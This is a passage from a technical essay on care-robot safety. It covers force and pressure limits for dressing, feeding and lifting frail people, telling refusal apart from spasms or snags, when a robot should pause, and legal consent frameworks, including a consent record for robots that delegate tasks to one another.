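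Fraunhofer calculated its limits for a group that was 70% male, whereas most care-home residents are women. In the team's statistical model, the median pain threshold for blunt clamping of a woman's forearm muscle is about 63 N, well below the 100 N limit, and one woman in 20 would feel pain by about 29 N. Even these estimates are for healthy women of working age.

In healthy people, pain gives warning before injury. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force that first hurts. That margin may disappear in someone who has thin skin, takes blood thinners or has nerves that no longer transmit pain well. They might bruise before they feel pain, and if they have dementia, they might feel pain but be unable to say so.

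The heel fractures in the exoskeleton trial suggest that bone can also fail without an obvious blow. The American reports on patient lifts confirm that handling can break bones and tear skin, but they don't include the forces involved, so nobody can derive a safe limit from them. Setting a limit for frail people would require measurements of force alongside records of injury, but researchers cannot ethically press volunteers until their skin tears or their bones break.

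The limits for workers also concern accidental contact, which should be rare and short. A care robot touches people on purpose, for minutes at a time, often in the same places every day. A pressure that is harmless for ten seconds can cause pressure sores if it lasts for hours, because it can stop blood reaching the skin. Fraunhofer's participants also wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds to keep their muscles relaxed, whereas someone who is frightened or trying to get away will be tense.

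The clamping machine measured force only in the direction of the plunger, so the experiments produced no limit for sideways drag, or shear. A draft standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, would add limits for sliding contact, including shear, but only up to the shoulders, and ISO excludes medical devices from it. DGUV advises designers of factory robots to keep the robots away from the head and never let them touch the eyes or larynx. A robot that feeds, shaves or washes someone cannot stay away from the head, and none of the 29 points is inside the mouth.

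### Where the 18 N threshold comes from

Dressing studies use much lower forces. Hao and colleagues set their force threshold, the measured force at which the robot must stop or yield, at 18 N. They cite *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* for this figure, but that study ended a trial at 15 N. Neither paper explains the 3 N difference or connects either figure with research on pain or injury.

The earlier study also used a threshold of 5.4 N when choosing the robot's next movement. The researchers set it empirically from the forces recorded in successful, safe dressings, and thought participants would find it comfortable. The threshold therefore reflects the force involved in a normal dressing rather than the limit of what an arm can bear.

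The 10 people in the main test were 19 to 36 years old and held their arms steady, and the 11 who were dressed to collect the training data were 22 to 50. The researchers acknowledge that people who need help with dressing are generally older. They expect their method to work for older people if the force model is trained on their data, but they had not yet tested this.

18 N is probably cautious for a healthy forearm, since it is about a ninth of the ISO/TS 15066 force limit and less than a fifth of Fraunhofer's. But no force threshold at the wrist can rule out excessive pressure on a small area. If the whole 18 N passes through 0.3 cm² at the edge of a button, the pressure is 60 N/cm², which exceeds Fraunhofer's limit of 50 N/cm².

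A threshold based on ordinary dressings can still help detect that something unusual is happening. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), the robot uses such a threshold to detect snags. When the force passes an empirically chosen value, the robot pauses, then either adjusts its path or asks the user for help through a chatbot. Developers should describe exceeding the threshold as a sign of trouble, but they should not present the threshold as proof that any smaller force is safe.

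### Keeping the robot below a limit

Some protection can be built into the hardware. Rounded edges and padding spread a force over more skin, and a gripper that opens mechanically at a set pull would release the sleeve even if the software failed. The total force still needs its own limit because, as DGUV points out, padding can make the surface pressure negligible while the force overloads deeper tissue.

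Torque caps limit how hard each motor can turn its joint, but the resulting force depends on where the robot touches the person. A cap of 14 newton-metres allows 20 N at a gripper 70 cm from the joint and 70 N at a point on the robot's arm 20 cm from it. A cap that looks safe for the gripper can therefore let the robot's elbow press hard against the person's chest.

Speed caps matter most for bumps. If a robot part of mass m hits tissue of stiffness k at speed v, and nothing absorbs energy, the peak force is roughly

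F = v√(mk)

DGUV's guidance models the forearm as a spring of 40 N/mm and the face as one of 75 N/mm. A 4 kg robot part moving at 25 cm per second would hit the forearm with about 100 N and the face with about 137 N. The part would have to move at less than 12 cm per second to keep the force on the face below 65 N. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula treats the head as fixed, and Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) note in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that nobody had tested the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 on people.

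A force threshold can trigger a protective stop, a halt that the robot starts by itself when a safety limit is crossed. The force goes on rising until the robot has actually stopped, by approximately

extra force = stiffness × speed × delay

If the 300 N/m spring from the earlier dressing example moves at 5 cm per second, a reaction delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.5 N. If a rigidly controlled arm presses the woman's forearm against a bed rail at the same speed, the soft tissue is the only spring, at 40,000 N/m, and the same delay adds 200 N. A force threshold alone is therefore little use on a stiff robot, and even a soft robot has to check the force often. Each step of Hao and colleagues' policy took about a second, so if a program checked the force only once per step, the spring could add another 15 N before the program reacted.

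Low stiffness also carries a risk. A spring of stiffness K stretched by a force F stores energy of F²/(2K). At 18 N, a spring of 300 N/m stores 0.54 joules, but a softer one of 100 N/m stores 1.62 joules because it stretches further. If the cuff suddenly comes free, that energy can throw the gripper forward. If 0.54 joules landed on 2 cm² of skin, the energy density would be 0.27 J/cm², above the 0.18 J/cm² that the draft machinery standard allows for one class of brief contact. In a controller, the spring exists only in software, so the developer can limit the energy by capping the gap between the target and the gripper, adding damping, or making the controller slow down once it has used a set amount of energy.

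A safety filter checks each movement the policy proposes and can reject it. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* uses a filter that discards movements with a predicted force above 5.4 N and picks the remaining one that the dressing policy rates highest. In 240 trials with people, the force exceeded the threshold by 0.089 N on average, counting steps below it as zero, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 N for the two alternatives. The sleeve also covered more of the arm, 81% instead of 71%, because avoiding high forces helped the robot avoid snags.

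The filter has one serious gap. In about 4% of time steps, every movement it considered had a predicted force above the threshold, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted force. A care robot's filter should always include stopping or easing the tension among its options, and choose one of them when nothing else is safe.

A learned filter should not be the final safeguard. When DGUV's guidance calls for measuring a robot's contact force, the test may rely only on limits that count as safety functions, which must keep working after a single fault. Ordinary research software would not normally qualify. A dressing robot could use the learned filter to choose comfortable movements and a separate, simpler circuit to stop the motors if the filter fails.

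### Different limits for different parts of the body

Tactile skin, a layer of touch sensors over a robot's arm, lets the robot apply a different force limit to each part of a person's body. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it for bed bathing, where a robot reaching across someone to wash an arm may also press on their stomach.

The research began with a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Participants looked at a drawing of a soft, human-shaped robot and marked where they would accept its touch on a diagram of a body divided into 37 regions. They chose the arms and hands most often, favoured the back for firmer support, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals.

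The researchers turned the answers into starting limits with the formula

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × preference ratio

The pain limit comes from the Fraunhofer experiments. The preference ratio is how often people chose a region, divided by how often they chose the most popular one. If the forearm has a pain limit of 100 N and a ratio of 1, its comfort limit is 70 N. A region with a pain limit of 60 N and a ratio of 0.4 would have a comfort limit of 16.8 N.

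The ratio sensibly lowers the limit where people dislike being touched. But the survey covered where a robot could touch people, not how hard, and people may accept touch on parts of the body that are easily hurt. The factor of 0.7 is also less cautious than it looks, because in Fraunhofer's model about 60% of working-age women would already feel pain from 70 N of blunt clamping on the forearm.

The starting limits then change with what the person says. If she says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers the limit for her abdomen slightly and moves away. It then runs a simulation to rank the contacts by priority, and resumes. The ranking is necessary because easing the pressure on one part of the body can increase it on another, so lower-ranked limits can still be exceeded. The simulation took about 52 seconds on average, falling to around 30 as the robot learned her preferences.

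Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system, and seven preferred it to a simpler method that reacted only when a force crossed its limit. Comfort ratings differed little (4.82 against 4.65 out of 5), as did safety ratings. In a separate test, 10 of 11 people preferred describing how the contact felt to giving a number in newtons. That is encouraging for everyday use, but a person who cannot describe discomfort would have limits based on other people's bodies and preferences.

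For each body part, the system accepts requests to increase or decrease the force by a large or small amount, but none of these requests tells it to stop washing. A developer would also need to prevent requests for more force from raising a limit above a ceiling set by a clinician.

### Lifting takes hundreds of newtons

The main objection to low force limits is that some care would become impossible. A person who weighs 50 kg needs about 490 N of support. ISO/TS 15066 allows 210 N on the back and shoulders and 220 N on the thighs and knees, a total of 430 N, so a robot supporting her there would exceed at least one limit just by holding her. An 18 N threshold would stop the robot before it had taken 4% of her weight.

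The objection rules out a single force limit for every task, but not force limits altogether. A mattress supports her whole weight without harm because it spreads the load. If a robot's arms supported her over 800 cm², the average pressure would be about 0.6 N/cm². If half her weight rested on a 10 cm² ridge, the pressure there would be about 25 N/cm². During a lift, the robot should therefore limit local pressure, squeezing and shear separately from the force that holds her up.

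A robot lifting a person should also limit unexpected changes in load. If a 50 kg person pushes with 30 N, the total load changes by only about 6%, which is too little to trigger a 600 N cap. A robot that continually calculates the load it expects could respond to the 30 N difference. The calculation has to include the robot's own movement, because accelerating the person upwards at 0.5 m/s² adds 25 N. Smooth, slow lifts make small differences easier to detect.

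Limits should also change during a task. The table shows how a developer might set them out. The numbers are illustrative, and a clinician would have to adjust them for each person's skin, bones and joints.

| Task and phase | Region at risk | Expected force | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing, cuff over the hand | Thumb and fingers | 1–3 N | 5 N |
| Dressing, sleeve past the elbow | Elbow and shoulder | 3–8 N | 12 N, lower for a painful shoulder |
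| Washing the forearm | Skin | 3–6 N inwards | 10 N inwards, 3 N of drag |
| Feeding, spoon at the lips | Lips, teeth and gums | Under 0.5 N | 1 N |
| Lifting, arms sliding under her | Back and thighs | 5–20 N | 30 N |
| Lifting, carrying her | Back, ribs and thighs | About 490 N in total | 30 N from the expected load, plus a cap on local pressure |

The robot would need to respond differently in each row when it crosses a limit. It can stop pulling a sleeve immediately, but it cannot simply stop supporting a person.

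### When a gentle force is still coercive

None of these limits guarantees that a person can refuse. A robot that pulls with 9 N is well below every published limit, and a strong adult could easily pull free. But if a woman can pull with only 6 N, the robot could hold her arm in the sleeve for as long as the routine lasted, without hurting or bruising her.

A frail person can be too weak to refuse care by triggering the robot's force threshold. If the robot stops at 15 N and already pulls with 5 N, she would have to add 10 N to stop it. Lowering the threshold to 6 N would let her stop the robot, but ordinary friction from a sleeve can exceed that, so the robot would often stop when she was content. A developer can instead make the robot stop when the force changes suddenly, though a snag can produce the same change.

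A robot can confine a person without measurable force. If the gripper holds her sleeve in place and she has stopped pulling, the force sensor may read close to zero. A robot arm resting across the front of her wheelchair might not touch her until she tries to stand.

In Fraunhofer's clamping tests, volunteers had a protection that a force limit does not provide. Each held a switch, and the machine could press only while they kept it in the middle position. When they pushed it further, the plunger sprang back. Even a weak volunteer could end a painful contact with one hand, without overpowering the machine.

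## Telling refusal from a spasm, a snag or a change of posture

The volunteers in Fraunhofer's tests could use a switch to end a painful contact. A woman with advanced dementia and one arm in a sleeve probably couldn't, so the robot has to judge from her movements, words and face whether she wants it to stop. This is hard because many harmless events produce the same force at the gripper as a refusal.

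### Causes of the same force

| Cause | Signs that may identify it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Pushes away from the robot, eases when it withdraws, returns when it comes back | Stop, slacken the sleeve and ask; withdraw if she still objects |
| Pain | Starts at one joint angle or one point of contact, often with a wince or cry | Stop, return to the last comfortable position, ask where it hurts, tell a carer |
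| Paratonia | Appears while something else moves the limb | Stop, tell her what comes next, then move slowly with breaks |
| Spasm | Sudden and strong, then fades by itself | Give way, wait, check that she is all right |
| Tremor | Small and rhythmic | Follow it softly and carry on slowly |
| Reflex bite | The jaw clamps when the spoon touches the teeth or gums | Hold the spoon still until the jaw relaxes |
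| Caught garment | Force rises as the robot moves, while the arm stays still | Slacken the cloth, back up and free it |
| Change of posture | The arm moves to a new place and stays there | Follow the arm or wait until it settles |

None of these signs is conclusive. A woman who clamps her arm to her side produces the same rising force and motionless arm as a caught cuff. Causes also overlap. *Muscle Tone Physiology and Abnormalities* explains that paratonia can occur in any direction of movement and lacks the "catch", the sudden block a doctor feels when stretching a spastic muscle. But *A Randomized, Placebo Controlled Pilot Trial of Botulinum Toxin for Paratonic Rigidity* notes that the strength of paratonia varies with how relaxed the person is. A frightened woman may therefore stiffen by reflex and want the robot to stop at the same time.

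The right response can also depend on where the robot is. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) explain that if a spasm throws someone's head forward as a spoon approaches, the carer must quickly pull the spoon back. If the spoon is already in the mouth, the carer should let it move with the head. A reflex bite needs a different response, and Holt International's *Feeding Strategies and Techniques* (2024) lists removing a spoon or cup from a reflex bite as a separate technique.

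For almost every cause, though, the robot can first stop advancing towards its goal, while still supporting the person if it is lifting them. It needs to identify the cause only before it starts again, because it can safely resume by itself after freeing a snagged cuff, but not after a refusal.

### A dressing robot that calls every hard pull a snag

Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) built a dressing system that measures force and asks the person what to do. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, they treat forces up to 15 N as normal, 15 to 35 N as a potential snag and anything higher as hazardous. They drew on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy people, who imitated the stiff arm postures common after a stroke.

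When the force exceeds 35 N, the robot pauses and tells the person through a chatbot that it has detected a snag. The person can free the garment or end the dressing. The robot can also try to free the garment by backing up and changing its path.

The researchers tested the system on two healthy members of their own group and deliberately snagged the garment by trapping the fabric against the robot or the person's limb. In 12 trials where the person could help, the force passed 35 N 31 times. Participants freed the garment in 25 of these cases and chose to end the dressing in the other six. In nine trials where the robot worked alone, it freed the garment in 20 of 23 cases and stopped trying in the other three after about 40 seconds. Successful recoveries took about seven seconds on average with either method. In three trials without safeguards, the force peaked between 45 and 60 N, and participants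 had to press the emergency stop.

This is a good argument for combining force readings with questions, but it doesn't show that the robot can recognise a refusal. The trials did not test refusal as a cause of resistance, and the system labels every hard pull a snag. A woman who drew her arm back would get a message about a snag, though the message would at least offer to end the dressing. A robot working alone could spend 40 seconds looking for another way to continue dressing her.

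The robot also asks late. In one trial that Rafiq and colleagues logged in detail, the robot paused only after the force had climbed from 15 N to 35 N, which took 7.6 seconds. Participants then had to type their answers, which is difficult with one arm in a sleeve. The researchers hope to add speech.

In three further trials, participants reported pain. The robot slowed down each time they asked, and ended the dressing if it could go no slower. Two trials ended this way, and in the third the participant was comfortable at the lower speed and finished. Slowing down is a sensible response to paratonia, but a sore shoulder will probably hurt at the same angle at any speed.

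### Contacts inside the mouth

Feeding researchers have done more to distinguish between causes. For *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (2017), participants and experimenters staged 12 kinds of anomaly, including a touch or sound from the user, aggressive eating and a frozen system. Refusal was not one of the 12, and pushing the spoon away would have counted as an anomaly, just as a software fault did.

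Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing*, used force to detect a bite. Their robot placed a fork in the mouths of 11 able-bodied people and withdrew it after sensing more than 0.3 N in one direction, which counted as a bite. If the robot detected no bite within 1.5 seconds, it withdrew the fork anyway, so people could reject the food by doing nothing. Any force above 3 N stopped the robot.

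This feeding system could mistake a push of the tongue for a bite, but the mistake would do little harm because the fork leaves the mouth in both cases. But after a bite, the controller yields less along the exit direction so that it can pull the fork free of the teeth or lips. That would be the wrong response to a reflex bite, in which the jaw clamps shut.

Jenamani and colleagues trained a classifier to separate four kinds of contact: an accidental bump, a tongue guiding the spoon, a spasm and a bite. Six people without mobility limitations acted out 3,072 contacts. The classifier uses force readings and camera images of the face from the first tenth of a second after contact. The robot then gives way to a tongue or a spasm and withdraws the spoon after a bite.

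The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Force and camera | Force only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New person, controlled recordings | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 14 people, less structured study | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Same study, after tuning to each person | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

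Tuning took only about ten examples of each contact per person. The researchers attribute the drop from 0.87 to 0.72 to the new participants, the looser setting and possibly changes to the robot. The 14 participants gave high ratings to the robot that distinguished all four contacts, but the researchers had told it the correct type of contact each time, so the ratings are for a robot that never misidentified a contact. The full system later fed 13 people with conditions such as multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy, who generally found it safe and comfortable.

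None of the classifier's four categories is refusal. If a woman pushes the spoon away with her tongue, the classifier will probably label the movement as guiding the spoon. The robot gives way, which is right for the moment, but it could then store the spoon's new position as her preference. For children, ASHA's *Pediatric Feeding and Swallowing* advises adults to interpret refusing a bite as a message rather than as bad behaviour. A feeding robot needs a category for refusal.

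Later work has not filled this gap. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (San, Ravichandram and colleagues, 2025) found that moving the utensil straight in and out produced the least force. The study assumed a still head, so the result doesn't cover someone who turns away.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) predicts when a person will want the next bite. A motion sensor on the person's glasses picks up chewing and head movements, and a microphone against the throat picks up swallowing and speech. A model trained on data from 14 people uses these signals to estimate the number of seconds until the next bite, and the robot moves the spoon forward only if the estimate is at or below a threshold the user has chosen. Most of the 15 participants without motor impairments preferred this to two simpler methods, and the system also worked for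 two people with motor impairments at home.

A feeding model that has learned only how long it will be until the next bite suits someone who is still chewing or talking, but it cannot predict that a person has had enough. The model also detects speech without recognising words, so "no more" probably delays the spoon much as any other remark would.

### Signals of refusal

Words are usually the clearest signal, but they can conflict with each other and with what the person does. In a video that Backhouse and colleagues analysed, a family carer tried to clean the teeth of a woman she called "Mum". The woman twice said she didn't want to and twice let go of the toothbrush. She also told the carer to be quick, held the brush for a moment and opened her mouth. The carer pressed on, and after two minutes the woman walked out with her teeth uncleaned. The researchers suggest that pressing on may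 have produced the mixed messages. A classifier that averaged these signals might rate her as half willing, so it would be safer to give a clear "no" more weight than ambiguous signs of agreement.

A face can show pain or fear, if the robot can see it. Padmanabha and colleagues left camera images out of their model partly because cameras on feeding robots often point away from the person, and natural head movements can take the face out of view. Gaze is also ambiguous. A woman who turns away from the spoon may be refusing it or reacting to a ringing phone, as one of the people fed in Jenamani and colleagues' study pointed out.

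The direction and duration of a force are more informative together than separately. A steady push away from the robot that eases when the robot lets go is more likely to be a refusal than a spasm. The robot can start reacting to a spasm within the first tenth of a second of contact, but it needs several seconds to check whether the resistance depends on what it does next. It should also remember earlier attempts, because a woman who draws her arm back every time the sleeve approaches is more likely to be refusing than one who does it once.

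Pausing can help identify the cause. If the cloth stays tight after the woman has relaxed her arm, the cuff has probably caught. If she relaxes when the robot stops and resists when it restarts, she may be refusing or stiffening by reflex. Telling her what comes next and moving more slowly may help distinguish the two. Lagerlund and colleagues noticed that eye contact, touch and clear instructions seemed to ease stiffness in the woman who tensed as carers rolled her over in bed to fit a lifting sling. They report that her signs of discomfort decreased when the carers adapted their approach. If the woman being dressed still resists after an explanation and slower movement, a reflex is less likely.

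A classifier can combine such signals by updating the odds that a movement is a refusal. If 50 of every 1,000 opposing movements are refusals, the starting odds are 50 to 950, or about 0.053. Each new signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the number of times more common the signal is in refusals than in other events. The ratios below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of refusal | Probability |
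|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing force | – | 0.053 | 5% |
| It lasts more than two seconds | 3 | 0.16 | 14% |
| She turns her head away | 2 | 0.32 | 24% |
| She says "no" | 20 | 6.3 | 86% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that the signals are independent. But people often pull back and turn away in one movement, and then the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice. A trained classifier can learn how the signals are connected, but only from examples of real refusals.

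### Labels from nursing scales

Nurses already have a tool for labelling those examples, the 13-item scale that Backhouse and colleagues used. *Reducing care-resistant behaviors during oral hygiene in persons with dementia* explains that observers score the duration of each behaviour from 0 to 4 and rate its intensity as mild, moderate or extreme. With intensity counted from 1 to 3, the highest possible total is 13 × 4 × 3 = 156.

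Trained observers agree well when rating resistance. In the scale's original tests, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. In the video study, observers agreed more closely on how long a woman resisted (average kappa about 0.91) than on how strongly (about 0.73).

The total score would make a poor label for a robot. A woman who quietly says "no" once scores 1 for duration and 1 for intensity, which adds one point out of a possible 156. The oral-hygiene study revised the scale to count each episode separately, which is closer to what a robot needs. Developers should also mark when each behaviour begins, so they can match it with the force readings.

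The scale also records behaviour without its cause. An observer could give a woman the same score for drawing her arm in against her body whether she was objecting or had paratonia. Developers should label pain, stiffness and snags separately, consult someone who knows the person, and let observers answer "unclear". They will also need far more data. The video study had only about 14 sections with a refusal, whereas Jenamani and colleagues had 3,072 staged contacts.

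### People whose faces or speech are atypical

A classifier trained on typical faces and voices can miss distress or detect it where there is none. Parkinson's disease can leave a person's face almost still, so a robot that looks for a grimace may miss their pain. Cerebral palsy can cause grimaces unrelated to the care, and the robot may stop so often that the person can't finish a meal. Speech recognition may turn a slurred "no" into another word or miss it.

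A missing signal should count as evidence only if the person would normally give it. If a talkative woman pulls back without a word, her silence is weak evidence that she isn't refusing. With a likelihood ratio of 0.5, it would lower the 14% in the example to about 7%. For a woman who hasn't spoken in a year, silence is no evidence, and the probability should stay at 14%. A classifier that treated both women's silence alike would be less likely to stop for the one who couldn't speak.

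The feeding scores suggest that tuning a robot to the individual helps, but examples of refusal are harder to collect than examples of bites. It would be unreasonable to ask a woman with dementia to refuse ten times to train a robot. A carer who knows her could describe her usual signs in advance, and staff could label refusals that occur in ordinary care. Until the robot has such examples, it should place little weight on a calm face or a lack of protest as evidence that she accepts care.

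### When to pause

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 opposing movements are refusals, and that a detector recognises 90% of refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 95% of other movements (its specificity). The detector catches 45 refusals, misses 5 and raises about 48 false alarms among the other 950 movements, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. A care home might conclude that the detector is unreliable and turn it down.

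During the study in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), the researchers changed their anomaly monitor to avoid false detections. This was reasonable because an experimenter was always ready to stop the robot. A resident alone with a care robot would not have that protection.

The two kinds of error have very different costs. A needless pause costs a few seconds and some irritation. A missed refusal means that the robot forces care on someone, possibly hurts her, and may teach her that objecting is useless. If p is the probability of a refusal, C the cost of a needless pause and M the cost of a missed refusal, pausing is better whenever

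p > C / (C + M)

If a missed refusal is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, the robot should pause whenever the probability of a refusal, p, exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. When the robot detects an opposing force and has no other information, p is 5%, so it should pause.

A good detector could change that. When it raises no alarm, the probability of a refusal drops to about 0.6% (5 refusals among some 908 movements), and carrying on seems justified. But this holds only if the detector is as accurate for this woman as it was in testing. If it detects only half of her refusals, the probability after no alarm is 2.7%, and the robot should still pause. The lack of an alarm is therefore a weak reason to continue, and the robot should also have positive evidence of a harmless cause, such as a camera image of the cuff hooked over her thumb or a tremor at her usual rhythm.

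The table compares three rules over the same 1,000 movements. It assumes ten opposing movements in each dressing and seven seconds for each pause, the average recovery time in the trials by Rafiq and colleagues. For the last rule, it also assumes that the robot can explain 700 of the 950 harmless movements and mistakes one refusal for a harmless movement.

| Rule | Refusals missed | Needless pauses | Pauses per dressing |
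|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only when the detector raises an alarm | 5 | 48 | 6.5 seconds |
| Pause at every opposing movement | 0 | 950 | 70 seconds |
| Pause unless the cause is clear | 1 | 250 | 21 seconds |

If the robot dresses her every morning, it overrides a refusal about once every three weeks under the first rule. Under the last rule, this falls to about once every three months, and each dressing takes roughly 15 seconds longer. Even if she needs 20 seconds to answer each time, the pauses add about a minute per dressing.

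The best rule is for the robot to pause on any unexplained resistance, then ask a short question that doesn't assume a cause. "Shall I stop?" is better than "I have detected a snag", because the person can answer it whether they are in pain, stuck or unwilling.

### Pauses and unfinished care

Experienced carers have reason to worry that frequent pauses could leave people unwashed or half dressed. A nurse in *Autonomy conquers all* describes a woman who did not shower for months before she allowed staff to help. A daughter interviewed by Backhouse and colleagues said she carried on through her mother's complaints unless they became really forceful, because undressing her again would be much harder than finishing. Pauses can also disrupt care that is going well. In another of the tooth-cleaning videos, the carer avoided long pauses, which the researchers thought might have broken the person's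 concentration. Jenamani and colleagues compared four feeding methods, and participants were least satisfied with the one that withdrew the spoon at any contact.

These objections are a good reason to keep pauses short and rare, but they don't justify pulling against resistance. Force may not even save time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Patterns of Care Providers and Resistiveness to Care*, analysed 70 videos of mouth care for 23 people with dementia. Of the carer behaviours they studied, physical control was most strongly associated with resistance, while checking the person's comfort and negotiating were associated with less resistance. Part of the link with physical control may arise because carers are more likely to hold someone who is already struggling.

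A personal baseline can prevent many needless pauses. If a woman's elbow usually resists with 4 N of force when she is happy to get dressed, the robot need not question her each time it measures 4 N. But the baseline should come only from sessions in which someone who knows her judged that she was willing. If it updates daily and she resists every morning for a month, the robot will come to treat resistance as normal for her and stop asking.

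After a pause, the robot can continue more slowly and gently, but only if she agrees again. What counts as valid agreement from someone with dementia is partly a legal matter. If she doesn't agree, she may accept less care or a different kind. Carers in the interviews replaced showers with washes at the basin, let a man's beard grow and left a jumper on back to front. A robot could offer to leave the cardigan round her shoulders, or call the care worker she likes best. If she is sitting in wet clothes and still says no, a person has to decide what to do, and the robot should tell that person that she refused.

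## Consent checks and the law on care against resistance

When the woman holds out her arm again after the robot pauses and asks, she may be agreeing to the cardigan or reaching for her tea. If she is agreeing, the robot still has to determine what she has agreed to, because permission to put on a sleeve does not extend to washing her neck.

### What a consent check must establish

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) brought legal ideas about consent into research on human-robot interaction. It starts from the law of intentional torts, under which someone can be liable for touching a person who has not agreed to it. The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis without experiments.

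One of their examples resembles dressing. A head waiter walks up to a guest and says "may I?", the guest extends his arms, and the waiter takes off the guest's coat. Neither man names the act, but both know what it is. Extending his arms does not mean the guest also consents to being patted down. A dressing robot relies on the same gesture and should interpret it just as narrowly.

A consent check must therefore establish who agrees, to which action, on which body part and for how long. The person must agree voluntarily, know enough to decide, and be able to withdraw consent at any time. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish five kinds of cue, and the table applies them to dressing.

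| What the cue does | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Grants consent | "Go on," with her arm held out | Put on that sleeve |
| Denies consent | "No," before the sleeve touches her | Do not start |
| Withholds consent for now | "Not yet" | Wait, then ask again |
| Revokes consent | "Stop," with the sleeve at her elbow | Stop and slacken the sleeve |
| Sets a condition | "Only the blue one" | Fetch the blue one |

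The law also recognises weaker forms of consent. Apparent consent exists when someone reasonably but wrongly believes that the other person agrees, as when a nurse takes a new patient's blood pressure without knowing that the patient hates being touched. Once the woman pulls away, a robot's developer can't rely on apparent consent, because it is no longer reasonable to believe that she agrees. This holds even though she wears a cardigan every morning and is already sitting in the chair where she usually gets dressed.

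Silence is not always agreement either. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes her through a part of town she associates with past trauma. The driver may have a legal defence, but ought to notice her reluctance and offer another route. A woman who closes her eyes and lets the robot dress her may be just as reluctant.

Asking for approval before every movement would burden the person, but asking once at the start is not enough, because consent can change at any point. The researchers recommend giving the robot a built-in way to suppress its movements, even automatic ones, as soon as the person's consent changes.

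### Haklidir's consent record

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes a consent record for robots that pass work to one another. The record is a machine-readable statement of who permitted which action, on which body part, and until when. In the paper's main example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The robot nurse delegates the patient's medication to a pharmacy robot, which assigns a bedside robot to give it. Hours may have passed by then, and the bedside robot has no access to the conversation in which the patient agreed.

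The record has six fields. For the cardigan, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who agreed | The woman herself |
| Permitted action | Put on the blue cardigan |
| Place or body part | Right arm, from hand to shoulder |
| Valid | 7:31 to 7:41 |
| Excluded | Touching her left shoulder |
| May the robot pass the permission on? | No |

The answer in the final row is "no" unless someone changes it. That morning, the care worker told the robot to get the woman dressed by eight, but nobody had asked her. Even this simple record would show the problem, because the robot could not have filled in the top row.

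Haklidir also measures how far a plan has drifted from the original permission:

scope creep = 1 − (permitted part of the plan ÷ whole plan)

Suppose she agreed to two sleeves and the buttons, and a second robot plans those three steps plus brushing her hair. The plan's scope creep is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The formula weights every action equally, so adding an intimate wash to nine permitted steps would give only 0.1. A robot should therefore reject any step outside the permission, however low the score.

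A second formula estimates the risk that an old permission no longer holds. It combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × vagueness

In the medication example, irreversibility is 0.6. Three hours have passed out of a permitted eight, which gives a delay of 0.375. The chain has a length of three out of a permitted five, or 0.6, and the vagueness of "daily care" is 0.3. The score is therefore

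0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

The threshold is 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, and the robot can go ahead.

Haklidir chose these weights and the threshold for illustration and notes that setting them properly would take empirical work. Small changes reverse the result. If one hour had passed instead of three, the score would be 0.445 and the robot would give the medication without asking. Swapping the weights for irreversibility and vagueness while keeping the three-hour delay would lower the score to 0.435.

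For care robots, a separate rule matters more than the risk score. Any action with an irreversibility of at least 0.7 needs fresh consent directly from a human, however low its total risk score. Haklidir puts physical contact with a vulnerable person in this class, alongside surgical incisions. A robot that followed the rule could not treat the woman's consent from yesterday, or a low risk score, as permission to dress her.

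Asking first is a good default, since nobody can undo an unwanted touch. Taken literally, though, it could require a question before every contact, and dressing someone once may involve dozens of contacts. Haklidir warns that people who face too many requests start approving them out of habit. It would be more practical for the robot to ask before each sleeve, before the buttons and after any unexplained resistance, which would usually mean three or four questions.

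The framework does not yet model withdrawal, which is its most serious gap for care. If the woman agrees at 7:31 and pulls back at 7:33, her permission remains valid in the record until 7:41. A developer would have to add a status that can be active, suspended or withdrawn, and make the controller check it each time before advancing the sleeve. Unexplained resistance would suspend the permission, a clear "no" would withdraw it, and only a new agreement would reactivate it. With several robots, the change also has to reach all of them in time, which Haklidir regards as an open engineering problem.

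The framework also cannot detect whether someone pressured the person into agreeing, which Haklidir says could happen in eldercare. Consent that a robot has only inferred from behaviour, which the paper calls consent "fabrication", is also unreliable. The record should therefore quote the person's words or describe her gesture, so that a carer can check the robot's interpretation. All of this is still only a design, and nobody has tested it with people who need care.

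### Agreement from a person without legal capacity

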